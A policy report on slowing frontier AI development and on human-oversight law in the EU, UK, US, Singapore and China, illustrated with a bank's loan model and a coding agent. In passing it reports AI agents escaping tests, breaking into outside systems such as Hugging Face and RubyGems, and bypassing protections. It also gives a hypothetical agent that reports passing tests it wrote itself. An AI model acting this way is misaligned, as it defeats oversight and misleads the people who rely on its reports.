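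By November, Amodei was proposing laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Amodei still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

*How to Pace the US Frontier* (Lifland et al., 2026) suggests capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and requiring a delay before a new model may do AI research. With a six-month delay, at most two generations of models a year could build on each other.

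OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Each company would promise not to train a model to a loss below a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

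Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in response. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable agent.

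In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. This is a strong objection to voluntary limits that the leading companies design, but a weaker one to laws, provided that those companies don't write them.

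A company that pauses alone may also lose its lead. Anthropic argued in June that such a pause would change which company is ahead without giving society a real chance to deliberate. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several companies in more than one country to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Verification is especially hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and any developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

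When a company restricts one AI model, work can shift to its other models, as happened at OpenAI. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total barely changed. A rule that covers only the most dangerous model may therefore slow AI research less than it seems to.

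The objection that pausing means losing the lead matters less when the pause is short and meant to fix a specific fault. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Those repairs were worth making whether or not any rival stopped too.

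## European Union law on human oversight and explanation

The speed limits Amodei wants are still proposals, but the European Union (EU) already has binding rules on human oversight of AI. Most of them are in the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which applies in stages. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has limited fully automated decisions about people since 2018.

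### Autonomy and use

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Autonomy is in the definition mainly to separate AI from other software, rather than to set stricter rules for more autonomous systems, and little of it is required. Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself, even from data that a person typed in, so the loan model and the coding agent both qualify.

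The Act's rules are stricter for some uses than for others. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside check under EU safety law, or if it is a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, hiring and essential services.

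Scoring people's creditworthiness is on that list, so the bank's loan model is high-risk whether an officer reviews every score or the software sends out refusals with no human involved. The high-risk duties would not apply to the same network if it only forecast how many customers will visit a branch. The Act exempts listed systems that do minor or preparatory work, unless they profile people, as credit scoring does. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so a model that scores companies falls outside it.

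Because the law regulates AI systems by use, authorities do not have to measure autonomy, which would be difficult given that existing scales conflict. But a very autonomous system can be subject to few requirements if nobody intends it for a listed use.

### Logs and instructions

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A bank that buys its loan model is a deployer, and one that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

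Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs in use. For the loan model, a useful entry would contain the applicant's 20 facts, the version of the model, the score and any change an officer made. But the Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use took place, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the match.

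Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, oversight measures and how to read the logs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The article doesn't ban black boxes, even in the high-stakes cases where Rudin would. The neural network with 12,301 parameters could probably meet this requirement if officers had a workable way to interpret its scores.

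### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". The provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act's accompanying explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it can't override.

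The article lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. The coding agent examples show what the duties would mean if the agent were high-risk.

| The overseer must be able to | Loan model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the model saw few self-employed applicants in training, and notices if refusals suddenly double | The programmer knows which tasks the agent often fails, and can see what it is doing |
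| Stay aware of automation bias | The officer remembers that a precise score can be wrong | The programmer remembers that a confident summary can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows that a 20% risk of default means four in five such applicants would repay | The programmer checks whether "all tests passed" refers to tests that the agent wrote itself |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can approve someone the model refused | The programmer can reject or undo the changes |
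| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The bank can switch off automatic refusals and send every case to an officer | The programmer can stop the agent without leaving a database half changed |

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and nothing in the list requires a person to approve each decision. An officer who watches the loan model from on the loop could therefore satisfy the article. Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but the experiments on approval give little reason to think that being aware of the bias is enough to resist it.

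The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check probably adds less than it seems to, because both people see the same picture and may make the same mistake. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match by the police can do far more harm than one at a stadium.

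### What the bank must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior officer who isn't allowed to overrule the model wouldn't meet that standard. The bank would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If it had reason to think the system presented a risk, it would have to suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities.

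The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The bank keeps its logs with the records that financial law already requires. The general minimum for keeping logs is six months, which seems short for lending, since a borrower may default years later.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 26 asks too little, because providers must design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but deployers don't have to put them into practice. This reading is possible but a bit harsh. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 assumes that they will carry out the measures when it mentions their freedom to organise their resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A bank that scores people's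 credit must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, and describe in that assessment how it will implement the measures (Article 27). But many other deployers don't have to write such an assessment. The paper gives employers as one example, and adds that a one-off or periodic assessment suits agents badly because their behaviour can change afterwards.

### The right to an explanation

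Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. A loan applicant can ask for one if the bank refuses the loan on the basis of the model's score and the applicant considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the bank must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, which a vague sentence about "credit history" would not do.

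Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does for fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

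A bank could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer click "confirm" on each refusal. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the person involved has no real influence on the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

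The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, so it doesn't settle what happens when a bank uses its own model. But the Court's reasoning suggests that a bank will struggle to call its decisions human if its officers nearly always follow the score.

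In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

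This ruling rests on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about automated decisions covered by Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act therefore adds most when an officer actually makes the decision, using the score as one input. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis that describes Article 86 as welcome but likely to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

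In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. The change would also make clear that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it, so a bank could no longer lose a case merely because an officer was available to read the application. Companies would still have to provide human intervention on request.

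### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses, but the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. The European Parliament had approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

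| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, the definitions and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; a deadline for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
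| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as loan scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So the bank doesn't yet have to comply with Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the 2026 regulation postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant who wants an explanation today is better off relying on the GDPR.

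Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a private bank puts its loan model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to the model only after "significant changes" in its design. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the condition as substantial modification. Neither wording makes clear whether retraining the model on newer loans would count. The rule gives banks a reason to put a model into service before the deadline and then leave it unchanged, which is bad for applicants if the model is poor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

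### The coding agent

A coding agent that repairs the bank's postcode form probably isn't high-risk, because that use isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The classification depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promotes them. An agent sold only for software development, with clear limits in every document, wouldn't count as high-risk.

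The coding agent could still affect the bank's duties in several ways:

- If the bank bought its loan model and lets the agent modify it substantially, the bank takes on the duties of a provider.
- The bank also becomes a provider if it turns a general agent into a tool for deciding loans. The agent's original provider must then help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use.
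- If an agent collects information about applicants and passes it to the loan model, the two count as a single system under the draft guidelines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026. They close a loophole, but a coding agent that deletes a customer database would still fall outside the high-risk duties, even though it could harm more people than one wrong refusal.

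### Rules for general-purpose models

European Union law has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products, including agents. The provider of such a model must keep technical documents, give information about the model to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

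Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large effects across the EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as part of the group, and its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This is the clearest case in which greater autonomy can add duties.

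Providers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to test the model with tools, as an agent would use it, and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable. The code has little on overseeing agents. It lists a model's ability to evade oversight as a source of risk, but doesn't cover emergency stops or specific procedures for keeping an agent under control.

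The 2026 regulation also puts the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, in charge of most AI systems built on their provider's own model. That would include a coding agent from OpenAI or Anthropic, but national authorities would still supervise a bank that uses it. If a company defies certain orders, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day.

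### AI-led design before release

The Act mostly regulates products, so it doesn't cover much of the work of developing them. It exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into use, as well as systems and models made solely for scientific research. A bank's coding agent could design a thousand loan models overnight without a person present, and the Act wouldn't apply to any that the bank discarded.

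The exemption matters less once the bank uses one of them, because the high-risk rules also cover earlier design choices. Article 10 requires suitable training data that has been properly prepared and labelled. If the agent had labelled loans that borrowers were still repaying as defaults, the bank would still be answerable. But the Act doesn't require anyone to have approved the agent's steps or understood its code, as a comprehension audit would.

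The law is less clear for frontier models. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission maintains that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The Act's explanatory text partly supports this. It exempts companies from the model duties when they use their own models for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights, but provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

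Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, said that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act's wording on such tests is meant for planned trials of a system, and a model that breaks out of a closed test doesn't fit that description well. Even if the Commission is right about models, its duties concern systemic risks and don't give people a defined role in research that AI carries out. The AI Office is at least following the subject. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), in November 2026 it presented a review of developments that included the automation of AI research.

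### Whether the Act is enough for agents

The Commission thinks the Act already covers agents, though it calls its views "only preliminary". It argues that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. After several companies reported that models had escaped from tests, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

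Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems, but they object that the Act's requirements suit systems with a fixed task. A credit model's accuracy is fairly easy to measure because borrowers either repay or don't, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have no single correct answer to measure against. They also argue that an automatic kill-switch works only if somebody can say in advance what should trigger it, and that rolling back an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not know enough about the model to explain the agent's failures to its customers.

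These are good points about the technology, but not all of them count against the law. If nobody can stop a high-risk agent in a safe state, then arguably the agent doesn't comply with Article 14 and its provider has to restrict what it can do. On that reading the article is strict, as a rule for high-risk uses may need to be. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise the Act for depending on roles and purposes that companies fix in advance, since agents change their behaviour and get new tools after release. The Commission's draft guidelines help with this only when the new use is on the high-risk list.

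Enforcement has barely started. The AI Office can now demand access to models and restrict or recall them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. By September the Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a public software library. This implies that the Commission thinks the rules cover at least some accidents in testing. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

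Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but the office needs more resources and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company told to withdraw a model can say it has switched to another one. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. A rule like that would probably improve the oversight of agents more than a new legal definition would.

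### Guidance and standards on Article 14

Article 14 doesn't specify how many cases an officer may review in a day or what share of errors the officer must catch. Companies are waiting for European standards to fill in some of the detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that the standards for high-risk systems were due in the last quarter of 2026, and warned that industry dominates the committee that writes them.

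The Commission also has to publish guidelines on these duties, and the 2026 regulation extended the guidelines to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The guidelines could settle whether a bank has to carry out every oversight measure that the provider recommends. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued its own *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. The most useful addition to any of these documents would be a requirement to test overseers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

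## Rules in the United Kingdom, the United States, Asia and the United Nations

The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR after it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, the part on automated decisions, with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They bind any organisation that decides how to use people's personal data. They apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

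The EU version of the rule on automated decisions starts from a person's right not to be subject to them. Under the UK version, a bank may automate loan refusals as long as it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

### Meaningful human involvement

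The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. It only requires anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. For now, the detail comes from draft guidance by the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. They have to do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the rest without human involvement. Designing or building the system doesn't count either, because that happens before there is an individual decision to review.

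The ICO's test is much stricter than Baum and Laux's causal test, under which a compulsory signature puts a person in the loop even if they never read the form. An officer who has until midnight to stop the day's refusals, or who clicks "confirm" 200 times, would fail the ICO's test unless they examined each case. In the ICO's recruitment example, a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. One process can therefore include decisions with and without real review, and the people who are turned down are less likely to get it.

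A bank that fails the test hasn't broken the law, but it has to provide the safeguards. This design seems sensible because people are bad at approving things in bulk, while an officer who reopens 20 contested refusals can give each one proper attention. But it depends on applicants knowing that they can object, and on banks being honest about which decisions their staff really make. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

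The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so a veto that no one ever uses would keep a decision out of that category. The police have to meet the stricter test, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can.

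### The ICO's questions about agents

These articles cover decisions but not the design of AI systems. The ICO still influences design, because developers train their models on personal data. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) reported that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had changed how they handle such data or promised to. The ICO had also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

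On the same day, 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The document isn't binding, as Rijo explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), but the answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Rijo counts 30 requests for evidence across six themes in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026). Eight concern transparency, including summaries after each task and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. Others cover tamper-evident logs that record which agent took each action, and what a developer should tell the companies that use its agents.

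The hardest request is probably the one about how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages. Suppose one agent collects an applicant's bank statements, another decides which payments count as income, the loan model produces a score, and a third agent writes the refusal. An officer who reviews only the score may be approving a decision that the second agent effectively made. The ICO's draft criteria were written for a single decision with a single reviewer and don't specify where in such a chain the reviewer has to be.

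The statutory code is still to come, but the ICO's later report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), gives some idea of the regulator's thinking. Its central finding is that language models and agents don't create new data protection requirements in online advertising, though they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. It adds that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility to an agent, and has to show appropriate understanding and oversight as it automates more.

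Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less satisfied with existing law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found the rules patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them, and objected that the law doesn't target the companies that create AI systems. The criticism is fair for autonomous systems. British law gives decent protection to people who are refused loans, but it has no rule on how people should supervise agents that build and test a company's next model.

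### American state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.

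The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Lack of oversight is therefore part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the law does not require developers to have a person approve or watch what a model does.

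Bodkin and colleagues object that rules triggered by public release miss the risks of automated AI research. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem. Developers must produce a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, but a large developer's framework must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that a model circumvents oversight there. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

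This law comes closer than any other in force to regulating AI-led development, but outsiders will learn little from it because the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The company also writes the framework it must follow, so it can make compliance easy by keeping the framework vague.

California's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authorities if lives are in imminent danger. An incident counts only if it causes harm on a catastrophic scale, if a stolen or tampered model or a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging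 Face's systems in July, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It seems California would not have required a report unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of this, including the thresholds, the published framework and the three-monthly summaries on internal use. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, set out the differences. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only the state can enforce the law. The shorter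 reporting deadline is useful, though it applies to nearly the same short list of incidents.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This requirement addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which leaves companies to describe their own compliance. The audits cover companies' safety procedures, so they differ from the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

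All these laws may not cover some of the models they were meant for. Kaplan reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model below that threshold isn't a "frontier model" in California or New York, though the laws may still apply to its developer because of a larger model. This definition already looks out of date. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

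### American rules on decisions about people

A bank that uses AI but does not develop it has no duties under the frontier laws. Other state rules are closer to the UK's because they depend on how a decision affects a person. California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or lending, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

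The regulations apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person has to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The ICO's test is nearly the same. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. A refused applicant can rely more on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusals since long before they used neural networks.

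Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, SB 24-205, covering both the developers and the users of systems that help make consequential decisions, including decisions about loans. It required developers to document their training data and known risks, so it also covered how systems are designed. Users had to assess each system's impact, give reasons for an adverse decision and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 while lawmakers and businesses argued over a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a Colorado lender's current duties.

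### Federal guidance and bills

American bank regulators have long expected banks to test credit-scoring and other models independently, document them and track problems that arise in use. The regulators revised their guidance in 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues quote its statement that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside its scope. The guidance covers the bank's loan model, which does one predictable thing, but not the coding agent that may have written it. A bank that followed the guidance carefully would still validate the finished model, and might well catch the mislabelled defaults that way, but it would have no guidance on what the agent should be allowed to access or change.

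US federal standards for AI agents are at an early stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, began an initiative on them in February 2026. It covers topics such as security and how an agent proves its identity and authority to other systems. Any resulting standards would be voluntary, though companies could write them into contracts.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

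| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into design, because evaluators inside a company could examine models before release and see how much of the work AI was doing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI development. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come after the company had already started using the model internally.

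### Singapore's steps for agents

Singapore has a government framework written specifically for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's digital sector, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them. It has four main steps, which the bank could apply to its coding agent like this:

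1. Assess and limit the risks in advance. The bank considers what the agent could damage and whether anyone could undo it, then gives it only the tools and data that it needs. Fixing the postcode form doesn't require access to real customer records. The agent also gets its own identity, so that logs show which agent did what and on whose authority.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable. The bank divides responsibility between managers, developers, users and suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval, such as publishing the new form or deleting data. It also checks whether the approvers are doing the job well, because of automation bias.
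3. Put technical controls in place. The bank tests the whole agent before use, including whether it follows instructions and calls its tools correctly. It then releases the agent gradually and keeps monitoring it.
4. Enable users to act responsibly. The programmers learn what the agent may do and how it tends to fail, and keep up the skills they need to check its work.

The order of the steps is a strength because the bank restricts the agent before it relies on anyone's attention, which fits the evidence that tired approvers miss most dangerous commands. The researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 also tied human approval to how risky and reversible an action is. The framework covers design in the sense of building and configuring an agent, but it has little bearing on how a frontier laboratory uses AI to train the underlying model. The framework is also voluntary,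 so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it, even if the company gives an agent every password it requests.

### China's rules and plans

Chinese law already covers the loan model. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, automated decisions have to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have it made solely by automated means. This resembles Article 22 of the GDPR.

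The separate *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of 2023 bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. They regulate design directly by setting requirements for the legality and quality of training data and for how people label it. But they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they do not cover the use of agents inside a laboratory to build the next model. They mainly cover content and data, and include little on who approves an agent's actions.

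China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover internal development as well as public services. The announcement was not a draft law, so it is too early to know whether the legislation will include human oversight.

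### Autonomous weapons

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. For now, states have to comply only with existing international law. Many of these weapons choose and strike a target without further human input once someone has activated them, so human control would have to mean something other than approving each action. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed since 2021 that people should exercise control mostly by setting limits in advance on the types of target, the area and length of time in which the weapon operates,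 and the scale of its use. People should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. A commander who approved an attack without knowing where the weapon might strike would have little control over it. Such rules would affect design, because the limits work only if the weapon is predictable enough.

### Three ways to decide when a rule applies

Most of these rules depend on what a decision does to a person, how large a developer or its model is, or what an agent has permission to do. The criterion a rule uses determines which systems it does not cover.

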